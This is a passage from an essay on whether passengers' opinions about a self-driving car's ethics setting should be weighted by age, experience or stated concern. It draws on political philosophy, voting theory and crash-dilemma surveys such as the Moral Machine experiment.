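The case for giving young people's opinions more weight is better when a rule will govern every car for a long time. Angell argues that how long a person will live with a decision is a good proxy for their stake in it. He grants that most policies affect everyone alive roughly equally. If each parliament's decisions ended with its term, only people likely to die during the term would have less at stake. But one parliament's decisions limit what later ones can do, as Brexit did, so the young live with the effects for longer.

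For a fleet, this suggests weighting people by their remaining years or by the lifetime of the rule, whichever is shorter. If regulators replace the setting every four years and the old one has no lasting effects, the student, the nurse and the retired man each have four years of exposure and should get equal votes. If the setting lasts 20 years, the weights are 20:20:15. Only a setting that lasts 60 years or more produces the full ratio of 60:35:15. A company can change software overnight, and the effects that would outlast a setting (street layouts, insurance terms, habits of walking and driving) are probably weaker than those of leaving the European Union, so the weights should vary only slightly with age.

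On a single ride, Angell's argument gives equal weights, because everyone in the car lives with the setting until they get out.

The main objection is that time is only part of a person's stake. *Too old to vote?* (Poama and Volacu, 2023) examines the case for reducing older citizens' votes, and Angell quotes its claim that most elections affect voters' interests equally on average. On the road, older people may have more at stake in each year of exposure, because a pedestrian of 80 is much more likely to die from a given impact than one of 20. Angell replies that age only has to reflect people's stakes more closely than equal votes do, and he would welcome better proxies. That may be enough for parliaments, but nobody has shown that age meets this standard for cars, and how often a person walks beside traffic could be a better guide.

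Another objection is that old people care about what happens after they die. A woman of 80 may care a great deal about how self-driving cars will affect her grandchildren's safety. Angell doubts that events after a person's death can harm that person, and he calls the objection inconclusive. But people answering a survey about an ethics setting say how others should be treated as well as what they want for themselves, so her concern is relevant even if she has no stake of her own.

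### Experience

In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed plural voting, which would give educated people extra votes. In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's summary, he argued that educated people have a better view of the issues and are more able to judge them impartially. Mill treated education and occupation as signs of good judgement, and an argument for weighting by age would use age instead. On this argument, people who have lived longer have seen more of accidents, illness and death, which makes them better judges of trade-offs between lives, and better judges should have more say.

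The weights would then rise with age. According to the website Zhurnaly, one family used a steep version of this rule, giving each person as many votes as they had years. The three children could decide the outcome when their parents disagreed, but could not outvote them when the parents agreed. In the taxi example, this rule gives weights of 20:45:70. The mean falls to 33.7, and the median falls to 10 because the retired man holds more than half of the votes.

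The evidence that moral judgement improves with age is mixed. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg and his colleagues followed a group of American boys for about 20 years and found that their reasoning about moral dilemmas became more sophisticated as they grew up. Later research with a questionnaire called the Defining Issues Test found that education predicted adults' scores better than age did. In 2010 Igor Grossmann and colleagues reported that older Americans, when discussing stories about social conflicts, were more likely than younger ones to consider several points of view, look for compromise and admit what they didn't know, which gives some support to the idea that experience helps. But all of this research measures how people reason, and nobody can check whether older people choose better ethics settings, because there is no agreed right answer.

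In reply to Mill, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others but denies that this gives them authority over anyone, so his objection doesn't depend on the evidence. He argues that power over people needs a justification they could reasonably accept, and that reasonable people can dispute any ranking of who is wise. He also warns that the trait used to pick out the supposedly wise group may bring biases with it. Selecting by age could have this problem, since many of today's older people have driven for most of their lives and may judge a crash from the driver's point of view.

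Brighouse and Fleurbaey also reject extra votes for experts. They argue that knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. Experts may still have more influence, but they should get it by persuading others. Older people could do this before a survey on a fleet-wide rule by explaining what they have seen. Three strangers in a taxi have hardly any time to persuade one another, so an older passenger's experience may go unheard. That is a loss, but it doesn't entitle the oldest passenger to decide for the others.

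Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow one exception, for groups whose members all want the same thing and differ only in how well they know how to get it. In voting theory, if each voter in such a group is independently right about a yes-or-no question with probability p, and neither answer is more likely at the outset, the best weight for each vote is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Suppose the retired man is right 70% of the time and the other two 60%. His weight is 0.85 and theirs are 0.41 each, so he outvotes them both and their votes never affect the result. The group is then right 70% of the time, compared with 69.6% under equal votes.

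Even that small gain doesn't apply to an ethics setting, because the passengers want different things. Some questions about a crash do have right answers, such as how likely swerving is to kill someone, but the car estimates those itself.

### Children's developing judgement

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them. Adults must give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". The committee that monitors the treaty said in 2009 that age alone can't determine how much a child's views count. The article covers decisions that adults make about a child, such as custody, and doesn't address how much each person's vote should count. But a car's ethics setting affects a child riding in the car, so a company that asks only adults would be ignoring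 the article's basic idea.

This suggests weights that rise through childhood and then stay level. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend this pattern. They would let power vary with competence only below a threshold and treat everyone above it equally, because publicly ranking adults by moral competence would humiliate those at the bottom. Age limits don't humiliate children like this, since most children pass them at about the same time.

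It is harder to say where to put the threshold. Tremmel and Wilhelm argue that excluding people under 18 from voting is not self-evident, because ideas about who should vote have changed so much. Austria has let 16-year-olds vote in national elections since 2007. Angell would require only that voters be able to live autonomously, and he thinks many 15-year-olds are. He also ties voting weight to remaining years of life, so a person's weight would jump from zero to its maximum at around 15 and then decline.

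In the second example, a 10-year-old asks for a setting of 90, which protects pedestrians at the expense of everyone in the car. The child may not understand that this makes their own death more likely, and few adults would accept a child's offer to take a deadly risk for strangers. Elections don't raise this difficulty. A company might reasonably give more weight to a child who asks for protection than to one who volunteers for danger, but it would then be judging the content of the opinion, which weighting by age is supposed to avoid.

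Another answer is to let someone else vote for the child. *Long-Term Economic Implications of Demeny Voting* describes the best-known version, in which parents with custody use their children's votes until the children come of age. It is named after the demographer Paul Demeny, but the idea is much older. Van Parijs recounts that in 1873 Henri Lasserre proposed giving a vote to every French citizen of any age, with fathers casting the votes of their wives and children. Fifty years later the French Assembly voted by 440 to 135 to consider votes for women together with proxy votes for children, but the government stalled and neither became law at the time. The only version Van Parijs knows of that was put into practice was in Tunisia and Morocco, then French protectorates, where fathers of four or more children briefly had a second vote.

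The historian Samuel Moyn wants Americans to explore a mix of proxy and weighted voting to counter the electoral power of the old, according to the University of Bath's *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy*.

A proxy vote protects a child's interests as the parent sees them, which can mean overriding the child's opinion. If the 40-year-old in the second example is the child's parent and casts the child's vote too, the mean falls from 53.3 to 40. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest a compromise that gives children power in proportion to their competence and gives the rest to a trustee. If the child keeps 40% of a vote and the parent takes the other 60%, the mean is 45.3.

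They argue that parents should act as trustees only for some decisions, because parents are good judges of their own child's immediate interests but have no special insight into children's long-term political interests, which the whole electorate can represent. Applied to self-driving cars, this would mean a parent could vote on a child's behalf about a single ride but would get no extra votes on a fleet-wide rule.

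Letting a parent hold a child's proxy works well when a family shares a taxi with one stranger, but it helps less when a child is travelling with a friend's parents or alone. People have also long disagreed about which parent should hold the proxy. Lasserre chose fathers, while the sociologist Stein Ringen chose mothers because his research on family budgets suggested that they more reliably put their children's interests first. Another proposal has fathers voting for sons and mothers for daughters. In a taxi, the proxy will usually go to whichever parent is on board.

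### Not having chosen the ride

In *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ask whether a car should make different decisions with children on board, because children have more time ahead of them and "had less agency in being in the car in the first place". They leave this question to future research and did not test it in their surveys.

Their question is about what the car should do, so it concerns life weights. The argument behind it, familiar from other risks, is that people who accept a danger have a weaker complaint when it harms them than people who had no choice. That supports protecting the child, but giving the child a greater say requires a further step. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's discussion of exit (leaving an arrangement) and voice (having a formal say in it) suggests one. An adult who dislikes the taxi's setting can wait for another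 car, but a child can't, so a vote is the only influence the child could have.

This gives children extra weight until the age when people start arranging their own journeys, and equal weight after that. If the company doubles the 10-year-old's vote, the mean rises from 53.3 to 62.5. As with the student, the extra weight works against the child's own safety.

Age is also a poor sign of who chose to be in the car. An 85-year-old woman whose care home booked her a taxi to hospital had little choice, and the same is true of an employee whose manager sent her across town. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly argue that people whom poverty pushes into bad jobs haven't freely accepted the terms. A passenger who can't afford any other way to travel is in the same position. Above all, pedestrians never agreed to ride in the car and have nothing they can decline. Anyone who takes lack of choice seriously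 as a reason for giving opinions more weight should give people outside the car a say before giving children a greater one.

Under a fleet-wide rule, children and adults differ little in whether they have accepted the risk. Neither can avoid the streets where the cars drive. Adults may have had some say, through elections, in allowing the cars, but it was so indirect that it hardly counts as accepting the risk.

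### Why "weight by age" is not yet a rule

These reasons favour different people. The next table applies them to the second set of passengers, who are aged 10, 40 and 78. They want settings of 90, 50 and 20, and have roughly 70, 40 and 10 years left to live, respectively. The weights are illustrative, since none of the arguments implies a precise weight for passengers in a taxi.

| Reason | Child : adult : oldest | Weighted mean |
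|---|---|---|
| Years left | 7:4:1 | 70.8 |
| Years left, with no vote before 15 | 0:4:1 | 44.0 |
| Experience (a vote per year of age) | 10:40:78 | 34.8 |
| Developing judgement | 0.4:1:1 | 44.2 |
| Did not choose the ride | 2:1:1 | 62.5 |

The means span 36 points, more than the 30 points between the two age curves in the earlier example. In the usual crash, the car swerves under the first scheme and drives on under all the others. A company that announced it would "weight by age" would therefore tell its passengers almost nothing about whether the car would swerve.

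Combining the reasons doesn't help much. Suppose the company multiplies years lived by years left, to reward both experience and stakes. The weights become 700, 1,600 and 780, and the mean is 51.5. This is close to the 53.3 that equal votes would give, because in the taxi the formula mostly adds weight to the 40-year-old, whose setting is already near the average. The formula gives people the most influence in the middle of life. André Toulemon, a French campaigner for parents' votes, thought influence should peak then, when a person is young enough for enthusiasm and old enough for experience.

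### A cut-off, a curve or a direct test

A company that settled on one reason would still have to turn it into numbers. A cut-off age is simple and easy to check, but it treats people on either side of a birthday very differently. A gradual curve avoids the jump, but the company would have to justify every point on it, including how much less a person of 46 should count than a person of 45. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept a cut-off for children partly because a child who gets a right too early may come to serious harm, while one who gets it late only has to wait. An old person who lost the vote to an upper age limit would not get it back by waiting. Arandjelović observes in *A Modest Proposal for Preventing the Votes of People with Short Life* that nearly everyone has rejected such a limit.

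The company could also directly measure what age is meant to indicate, instead of using age itself. Whether this is an improvement depends on the reason for weighting by age. If the reason is that some passengers didn't choose the ride, the company can check who booked it, which is more accurate than using age and avoids insulting anyone.

If opinions are weighted by age because age is a proxy for good judgement, testing judgement directly is riskier than using an age cut-off. The philosopher Axel Gosseries once suggested to Van Parijs that people below one age and above another should take a competence test, so that many under-18s would gain the vote and many over-70s would lose it. Such a test would be fairer to a capable 15-year-old than a cut-off. But failing it would be far more humiliating than being too young, and someone would have to write the questions. For a car's ethics setting,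 it might be acceptable to test only whether passengers understand the scale (that a higher number puts them in more danger), but a test that scored the quality of their ethical views would favour people who agreed with its designer.

If opinions are weighted by years left to live, using each group's own life expectancy is more exact but clearly worse than using one average for everyone of the same age. Van Parijs used group life expectancies to work out who would get three votes under his 25-year scheme, which requires an expected 50 more years of life. White women in the United States could expect 50 more years until the age of 31, and white men until 24. Black men dropped below 50 at 16, so they would never have had three votes. He calls this unacceptable because people would lose votes as a result of the same injustice that shortens their lives. He proposes using age alone and ignoring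 sex, race and education. The Kleinman Center's *One Future, One Vote* proposes the same thing, with a single average for everyone born in the same year.

### How a car would learn ages

A taxi company could record dates of birth from identity documents when people open accounts. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, introduced accounts for 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix in 2025 and linked them to a parent's account. But an account identifies only the person who made the booking. To weight everyone in the car by age, the company would have to get each companion to log in, accept the age they give, or estimate it with a camera.

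Cameras can't estimate age very precisely. In May 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of six programs that estimate age from faces. The lowest average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in its 2014 tests. Errors were nearly always larger for women than for men. Newer programs may do better, but a cabin camera also has to work in poor light and with people who are wearing hats or looking at their phones.

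How much an error in estimating age matters depends on how votes vary with age. Under Van Parijs's 25-year steps, a woman of 53 has two votes, but only one if the camera takes her for 56. Under a scheme with one vote plus one for each year left, the same mistake loses her about 3 of her 29 votes. Errors matter less under this smoother scheme, although every passenger's weight will be slightly wrong. With a cut-off or steps, most people's weights will be exactly right, and the company can ask for a document from anyone who appears close to a boundary.

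A fleet-wide vote could establish people's ages without cameras. An official ballot could take birth dates from the electoral register, though it would need another source for children. An online survey usually has to rely on the age respondents give. If people under 28 had six votes and people over 67 had one, a 70-year-old could gain five votes by claiming to be under 28.

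## What surveys show about age

Researchers have asked millions of people how age should affect a self-driving car's decisions, nearly always by asking whose life the car should spare. The answers are evidence about life weights. None of the researchers discussed here asked whether a 20-year-old's opinion should count for more than a 70-year-old's, so their results don't show what the public thinks of opinion weights based on age.

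The surveys show whether young and old people want different things. If they don't, weighting opinions by age will hardly change the result. Survey researchers also give extra weight to answers from age groups that are underrepresented in their sample, which is a reason for weighting by age that almost nobody disputes.

### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest data set comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016 and supplied the data for the voting model described earlier. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, the car had to kill one of two groups, each with one to five characters.

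Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested age, gender, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters, with two dilemmas for each. The site also randomised whether the car would have to swerve, whether one group was inside it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Young characters were therefore no more likely than old ones to be jaywalking, for example, so the researchers could isolate the effect of age.

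The effect of age was 0.49, which is the probability that visitors spared younger characters minus the probability that they spared older ones, averaged over everything else that varied. When one group is younger and the other older, the car must kill one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and are about 74.5% and 25.5%. Among the effects listed in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024), a critique of the experiment, only sparing humans over pets (0.58) and sparing more lives (0.51) were larger. The effect of sparing pedestrians over passengers, the closest to an ethics setting, was 0.10.

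The 0.49 measures how often visitors chose to spare the young. It doesn't show how many older people they would have given up to save one child, so it does not mean that they valued a young life 49% more than an old one. It also doesn't show how many visitors cared about age. The result would be the same whether all of them spared the young about three-quarters of the time, or 49% always did and the other 51% ignored age.

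The effect also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their preferences. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which consists mostly of Latin American countries and places with French influence. It was also weaker in collectivist cultures, which emphasize respect for older people more. A worldwide average hides these differences. Some countries also affect the average far more than others, because the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

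Visitors also chose to take part, so they may not be typical even of their own countries. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as settling what society wants. The site showed visitors exactly who would die and roughly how old they were, which a real car could only estimate.

### An option to treat people equally

Moral Machine visitors could not say that age shouldn't matter. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested the effect of adding that option. In their first study, as Paulo and colleagues describe it, they asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. With only two options, 96.1% wanted cars to save children rather than elderly people. When a third option was to treat both equally, 77.3% chose it, 22.2% chose the children and 0.5% chose the elderly.

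The wording may have favored the equal-treatment option, because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray changed the wording in a second study of 843 Americans. Support for equal treatment fell but was still a clear majority at 61.1%, while 38.8% chose to save the children. Only 17.9% chose equal treatment when the question was whether to save more lives or fewer, so respondents weren't just avoiding hard choices.

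The two-option result suggests that many people who chose equal treatment did have a preference. When the first study's respondents had to choose, 96.1% saved the children. If those who favored equal treatment had no preference, they would have split evenly, and the figure would have been about 61%. Most people seem to lean toward the child but would rather have a rule that ignores age. Someone can consistently think that a child's death is worse and object to a car that sorts people by age.

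The Moral Machine researchers replied with previously unpublished data. After the dilemmas, the site had shown some visitors a slider for each characteristic, set to match their answers, and let them move it. Over 99% of the 585,531 people who had this option moved at least one slider. They could have moved the age slider to the middle to show that age shouldn't matter, but the preference for the young remained strong. The researchers also pointed out that a car that treats everyone equally could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive.

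Paulo and colleagues doubt that the slider results are conclusive. Each slider's starting position was based on the visitor's earlier choices, which people may be reluctant to contradict. But they think Bigman and Gray's third option was unclear. Treating people equally could mean that the car ignores personal features and stays on course, or that it chooses a victim at random. People who like the first idea might reject the second.

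Both sides' data show that very few people want cars to favour the old. How many want cars to favour the young depends heavily on whether the survey lets them answer that age shouldn't count. Regulators can choose to disregard age, and German guidelines from 2017 already rule out distinctions by age, so surveys that offer this answer are a better guide to policy.

### How many adults for one child

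In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues measured how strongly a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes aged 18 to 75 preferred to save the young. They ran the survey in 2017 and published it in 2024. In their scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car, which can either continue, killing its passengers, or swerve, killing the pedestrians on a crossing. Each respondent made ten choices, with one to five people in the car and one to five on the crossing.

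The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. In the first, everyone was an adult of the same age, and respondents spared the pedestrians in 78% of choices. In the second, the pedestrians were adults crossing on a red light, and respondents spared them in 61% of choices. In the third, the pedestrians were 10-year-old children crossing properly, and respondents spared them in 89% of choices.

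From these choices, Habla and colleagues estimated that an average respondent would sacrifice 1.05 passengers to save one more adult pedestrian and 1.45 to save one more child pedestrian, with a margin of error from 1.23 to 1.66 for the child figure. This preference for children is much weaker than "save the children" suggests. The result is also less open to Bigman and Gray's objection, because respondents could have treated all ages equally by considering only the number of people, and on average they did not.

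Most respondents were also reluctant to have the car swerve at all, and this affected their choices more than age did. The average respondent wanted the car to swerve into one adult on the crossing only if it carried more than about four passengers, and into one child only if it carried more than about six. If a designer used this survey to count a child as 1.45 adults but ignored the reluctance to swerve, the car would swerve into a child to save two adults, which the average respondent opposed.

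### Fair innings

One common reason for sparing the young is that everyone has a claim to a normal span of life, so people who haven't had one yet have a stronger claim to be saved. This is called the fair innings view, after the cricket term for a turn at batting. The philosopher John Harris discussed it in the 1980s, and the health economist Alan Williams later applied it to medical care.

The fair innings view and counting the years a person has left can favour different people. Suppose a normal span is 70 years, and a car must hit either a 25-year-old with two years to live or a healthy 72-year-old who will probably reach 90. The fair innings view favours saving the 25-year-old, who has had much less than a full life, while counting years left favours saving the 72-year-old.

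The main objection to a rule that favors the young is that everyone who wants to go on living loses the same thing by being killed, the rest of their life. On this view, an old woman's claim to her remaining years is as strong as a young man's claim to his, and programming a car to save him instead of her treats her as worth less. Defenders reply that the rule treats whole lives equally, because every old person was once young and had the same priority then. But that is true only once the rule has been in force for a lifetime. Today's 80-year-olds grew up without self-driving cars, so they would have lower priority now without ever having had higher priority when they were young.

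*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) tested fair innings in a choice experiment with 89 people at a Dutch university. In each of 24 scenarios, participants chose one of two actions by the car, or neither. The actions differed in six features: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, fair innings, the legality of the car's action, and environmental damage. The researchers estimated how much each feature affected the choices.

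In scenarios with serious injury or death, an action scored 1.77 points lower if the victim had lived only part of a life, and 1.30 points lower if the victim had lived very little, than if the victim was near the end of life. In this type of model, a difference of d points multiplies the odds of a choice by e to the power of d. If the two actions were otherwise identical, participants would choose to harm the older person at odds of about 5.9 to 1 in the first case and 3.7 to 1 in the second.

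A simple fair innings view predicts the opposite order, since a child has lived fewer years than a young adult. Both estimates are uncertain, so the order may be due to chance. But Habla and colleagues cite a 1994 survey by Maureen Cropper and colleagues with a similar pattern. The typical respondent would give up more 60-year-olds to save a 30-year-old than to save someone of 20 or 40. The public's preference for the young may not very closely follow either fair innings or years of life left.

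The model of Gros and colleagues correctly predicted 63.8% of choices in data that had not been used to fit it. Participants strongly disliked choosing neither action, so a coin toss between the two actions would have been right almost half the time. The model's improvement over a coin toss is modest, and it comes from all six features together, so it doesn't show how much fair innings contributed. Of the participants, 80% were between 18 and 24 and none was over 54, although the researchers present their weights as society's preferences.

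### When people have to explain their answers

For a master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, Saarinen (2024) interviewed five people about crash dilemmas, then brought them together for an online discussion of just over an hour. In one dilemma, the car had to hit either a child or an elderly person. Three participants initially favoured sparing the child, mainly because a child has more years ahead. Two of them changed their minds after the discussion, so four of the five then opposed any priority by age or other personal characteristics.

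Saarinen suggests that people may favour such priority only when they don't have to defend it. The interviews don't fully support this, because the three participants had already explained their reasons one to one and kept their answers. They changed their minds after another participant argued that a car able to rank people in real time would need a database that invaded everyone's privacy, and that the ranking could lead to discrimination. Someone could accept this argument against giving cars data on people's ages and still believe that a child's death is worse.

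Social pressure may also have played a part. One participant said in his interview that most people would choose to hit the elderly person but few would say so. If he was right, a group discussion may have hidden the preference without changing it. A study of five people can't establish whether participants were persuaded or just embarrassed, but it does show that some people's answers about age are easy to shift.

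For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 experts who design, test or regulate self-driving cars, most of them from Western countries. The researchers described two crashes, then changed details such as the number of people or their ages to see whether the experts would change their minds. Five considerations, not including age, stood out in the answers: how many people would die, the rules of the road, who was responsible for the risk, whether the victims were good people, and protecting the car's occupants.

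A few experts mentioned age. One said that an old person could contribute a great deal to society while a young person did the opposite. Another argued that children in a self-driving car should share its risks, because their parents had decided to put them there. But the interviewers adapted their questions to each expert's earlier answers, so not everyone had to consider age. Milford and colleagues also say that their method can't rank one consideration above another. The interviews therefore suggest that age was rarely decisive for these experts, but not that they would reject it as a factor.

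### Do young and old respondents disagree?

About half a million Moral Machine visitors also answered questions about themselves. Awad and colleagues found that a visitor's own age had little influence on any of the nine preferences they measured, changing each by less than 0.1. Older and younger visitors leaned the same way on all nine, including sparing the young and sparing pedestrians.

In Sweden, Habla and colleagues found no significant link between respondents' age and how often they chose to save the larger group. Their best estimate is that the odds of choosing the larger group fell by 0.6% with each year of age, which would make a 70-year-old's odds about 26% lower than those of an otherwise similar 20-year-old. The margin of error includes no difference. They didn't report whether older respondents were less inclined to spare children.

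The three strangers in the taxi, whose settings fall from 80 to 10 as their ages rise, therefore disagree by age much more than real people seem to. This makes age weights less important for a fleet-wide rule than one might expect from the arguments about them. Suppose the effect for sparing the young is 0.55 among people over 40 and 0.45 among younger people, and each group is half the population. With equal votes, the average is 0.50. Giving everyone in the younger group a double vote lowers the average only to 0.48.

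Age weights still matter in a taxi, where one passenger's extra votes can decide the result. But if age is a poor predictor of what people want, the extra weight would go to whatever the youngest passenger happened to prefer, which might not be typical of young people.

### Correcting a sample by age

Survey researchers often weight opinions by age to correct a sample that has too many people from some age groups and too few from others. In this method, called post-stratification, each respondent's weight is their age group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

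Suppose a city surveys 1,000 adults online about the setting for its driverless taxis, and mostly young people respond. The numbers here are invented.

| Age group | Share of adults | Respondents | Weight | Average setting wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 30% | 600 | 0.5 | 70 |
| 35 to 64 | 45% | 300 | 1.5 | 50 |
| 65 and over | 25% | 100 | 2.5 | 30 |

Weighting lowers the average from 60 to 51, the average the city would expect if its sample had matched the population.

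Each respondent over 65 now counts five times as much as one under 35, which gives every adult in the city the same influence on the result. If the city has a million adults, each of the 600 young respondents represents 500 people and each of the 100 oldest represents 2,500, the same proportion as their weights of 0.5 and 2.5. If the city left the sample uncorrected, it would unintentionally give its young residents five times as much influence per person as its oldest ones, almost as steep a ratio as in the six-to-one voting scheme described earlier.

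The weights would also change with the sample. If too many older people had responded, younger respondents would get the larger weights. If the sample had matched the population, every weight would be 1. A rule that gives young people more votes because they have more years ahead would do so regardless of who responded. A city that wanted such a rule would still need to correct its sample first to know how much influence it was giving each group.

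Correction assumes that the older people who responded think like those who didn't, which may be wrong if only those keenest on technology answer online surveys. It also makes the result less precise, because a quarter of the total weight goes to 100 people. By the usual formula, the corrected survey is only about as precise as a balanced one with 690 respondents. Weighting also can't make up for a group that is missing entirely, such as people over 54 in the Dutch experiment.

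Awad and colleagues ran a correction of this kind on the Moral Machine data and took the result as a sign that the data were reliable. Preferences in the data varied little with age, so correcting for age alone should make little difference. If two age groups differed by 0.1 and the sample had 30 percentage points too many of one group, the correction would move the average by 0.03.

If every passenger in a taxi votes, there is no sampling bias to correct, because the passengers are the whole group.

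## Weighting people by how much they say ethics matters to them

A taxi company can weight votes by stated concern by adding one question to its app, such as "From 1 to 7, how much does it matter to you that this car behaves ethically?" Each passenger's answer becomes their weight. Suppose the 10-year-old answers 6, and the 40-year-old and the 78-year-old both answer 3. The child holds half of the total weight, and the mean of the three passengers' settings (90, 50 and 20) rises from 53.3 to 62.5.

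A rating is easier to collect than an age but harder to interpret. Four passengers could all answer 7 for different reasons. One feels strongly because a car killed his brother at a crossing, and a low setting would upset him for days. Another has thought carefully about crashes and holds a moderate view without much feeling. A third thinks of himself as a moral person, and any lower number would sound wrong to him. The last holds her setting on principle and won't accept any other.

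If the rating reflects a strong preference, extra weight might leave the passengers more satisfied overall. If it reflects careful thought, Mill's argument that better judges should have more say applies again. A flattering self-image gives no reason for extra weight, and unwillingness to compromise gives at most the practical reason of avoiding a quarrel. The company can't tell from a rating of 7 which of these is behind it. It also can't tell which setting the passenger wants, since a mother who asks for a setting of 0 to protect the children beside her may care about ethics as much as anyone.

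### The case for counting strong preferences

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl considered a case in which a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a minority of almost half very strongly prefers another. Kendall and Carey's *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968) quotes him as saying that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation", where "the Rule" means that the majority wins.

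Suppose 51 of 100 residents slightly prefer a fleet-wide setting of 40 to one of 60. The other 49 walk to work and strongly prefer 60. If the difference matters five times as much to each walker, weighting votes by how much it matters gives 60 a win of 245 to 51, although 40 would win an equal vote.

Kendall and Carey start with the example of two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four don't much mind what they do, but Mr Smith badly wants to sit and talk, because he is too tired for cards or a film and has listened to chamber music all afternoon. Some theorists would let him decide, because the others lose little and it avoids conflict. If the couples meet often, they may all do better by letting whoever cares most decide, since each of them will sometimes be that person. Strangers sharing a taxi meet only once, so a passenger who gives way won't benefit from the others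 giving way later.

Kendall and Carey themselves deny that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. They point out that Dahl appeals to stability and gives no ethical reason for overriding the majority. Stability matters more in a country where an angry minority might revolt than in a taxi, where an angry passenger is unlikely to do anything worse than get out.

People can also want one thing and think they have a duty to do another. A man who has just been paid may want most of all to leave and start a new life, yet go home to his family because he thinks he should. Similarly, a passenger who asks for a setting of 80 may much prefer to survive a crash but think the car should protect pedestrians. She might honestly answer 2 when the app asks how strongly she wants that setting, and 7 when it asks how much ethics matters to her. Before writing the question, the company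 would have to decide whether to weight desires or convictions.

According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, an anonymous set of student notes on the book, Dahl concluded that "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules". His examples were courts and the US Senate, neither of which records how much people say they care. A rating question does, so it avoids that failure, but it works only if one person's 7 means the same level of concern as another's.

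### Comparing one person's concern with another's

The claim that the difference matters five times as much to each walker is an assumption, and it isn't obvious what could confirm it. Dahl admitted he was perplexed about what judgements of intensity rest on, and Morgan, in a review of the book, called this perplexity peculiar. Economists had been arguing about the same problem for decades. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins held that no observation could show that one person gets more satisfaction than another. He retold a story in which an official in India told a Brahmin that everyone's happiness should count equally, and the Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed with the Brahmin but did not think science could prove him wrong. A company likewise couldn't prove that a passenger who claims a 7 feels no more than one who claims a 2.

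The economist John Harsanyi was more optimistic. His approach uses numbers that represent a person's choices between gambles. Suppose the adult, who likes 50 most and 90 least, would be equally happy with a guaranteed setting of 20 or a gamble with a 40% chance of 50 and a 60% chance of 90. The company can then score 90 as 0, 20 as 0.4 and 50 as 1. Harsanyi proved a theorem about adding such scores across people. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that if individual and moral evaluations both follow the standard theory of choice under risk, and one further principle holds, the better prospect is always the one with the higher sum.

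This doesn't settle how to compare people. The company could also score the adult's settings as 0, 4 and 10, which would describe the same choices but give the adult ten times as much influence on the sum. The length of a preference vector raised the same difficulty. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports what it calls the standard objection, that the numbers may have no connection with well-being. Amartya Sen pressed this objection in the 1970s. Harsanyi answered that people compare satisfactions all the time by imagining life in another person's position and with that person's tastes. Parents do this with their children every day, but three strangers in a taxi have little information about one another.

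Sen also showed that rough comparisons can be enough. We can judge that Nero gained less from burning Rome than all the other Romans lost without a precise scale. Suppose the company is confident only that the child cares at least as much as each of the other passengers and at most twice as much. The mean then lies between 53.3 and 62.5. In the crash used so far, the car drives on at any setting below about 68, so the company doesn't need a more precise comparison. But the rating formula treats a 6 as exactly twice a 3, which rough comparisons don't justify.

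Even the scale's numbering affects the result. If the app used 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same three answers would become 5, 2 and 2, and the mean would be 65.6 instead of 62.5. At best, equal gaps on such a scale represent equal differences in concern, so the gap between 3 and 4 equals the gap between 5 and 6. Using the answers as weights also requires a true zero, a point at which a person doesn't care at all.

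In *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020), each person ranks pairs of options by how strongly they prefer one option to the other, instead of giving numerical scores. If two people prefer the same option in a pair and their rankings have the same length, the paper assumes that the person who ranks the pair higher has the stronger preference.

In a taxi, the student and the nurse might both prefer a setting of 60 over 40, a cool car over a warm one, and silence over music. If the student ranks the choice of setting as the most important of the three and the nurse ranks it last, the student counts as caring more about it. Ranking removes differences in how people use numbers. But something has to come first in every ranking, so a passenger who cares mildly about the setting and even less about everything else looks just as concerned as one who cares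 deeply.

### Counting some people twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting external preferences, which are about what other people get, however well anyone could measure them. He contrasted them with personal preferences, which are about what a person gets for themselves. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer then benefits from their own preference and from an admirer's, which Dworkin considered a form of double counting.

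In a later version of Dworkin's argument, some people want the preferences of a woman named Sarah to count double. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) discusses the argument and leaves open how their wish would change the total. It treats the problem as a moral inconsistency, since a method that is supposed to treat people as equals would give weight to a wish to treat them unequally.

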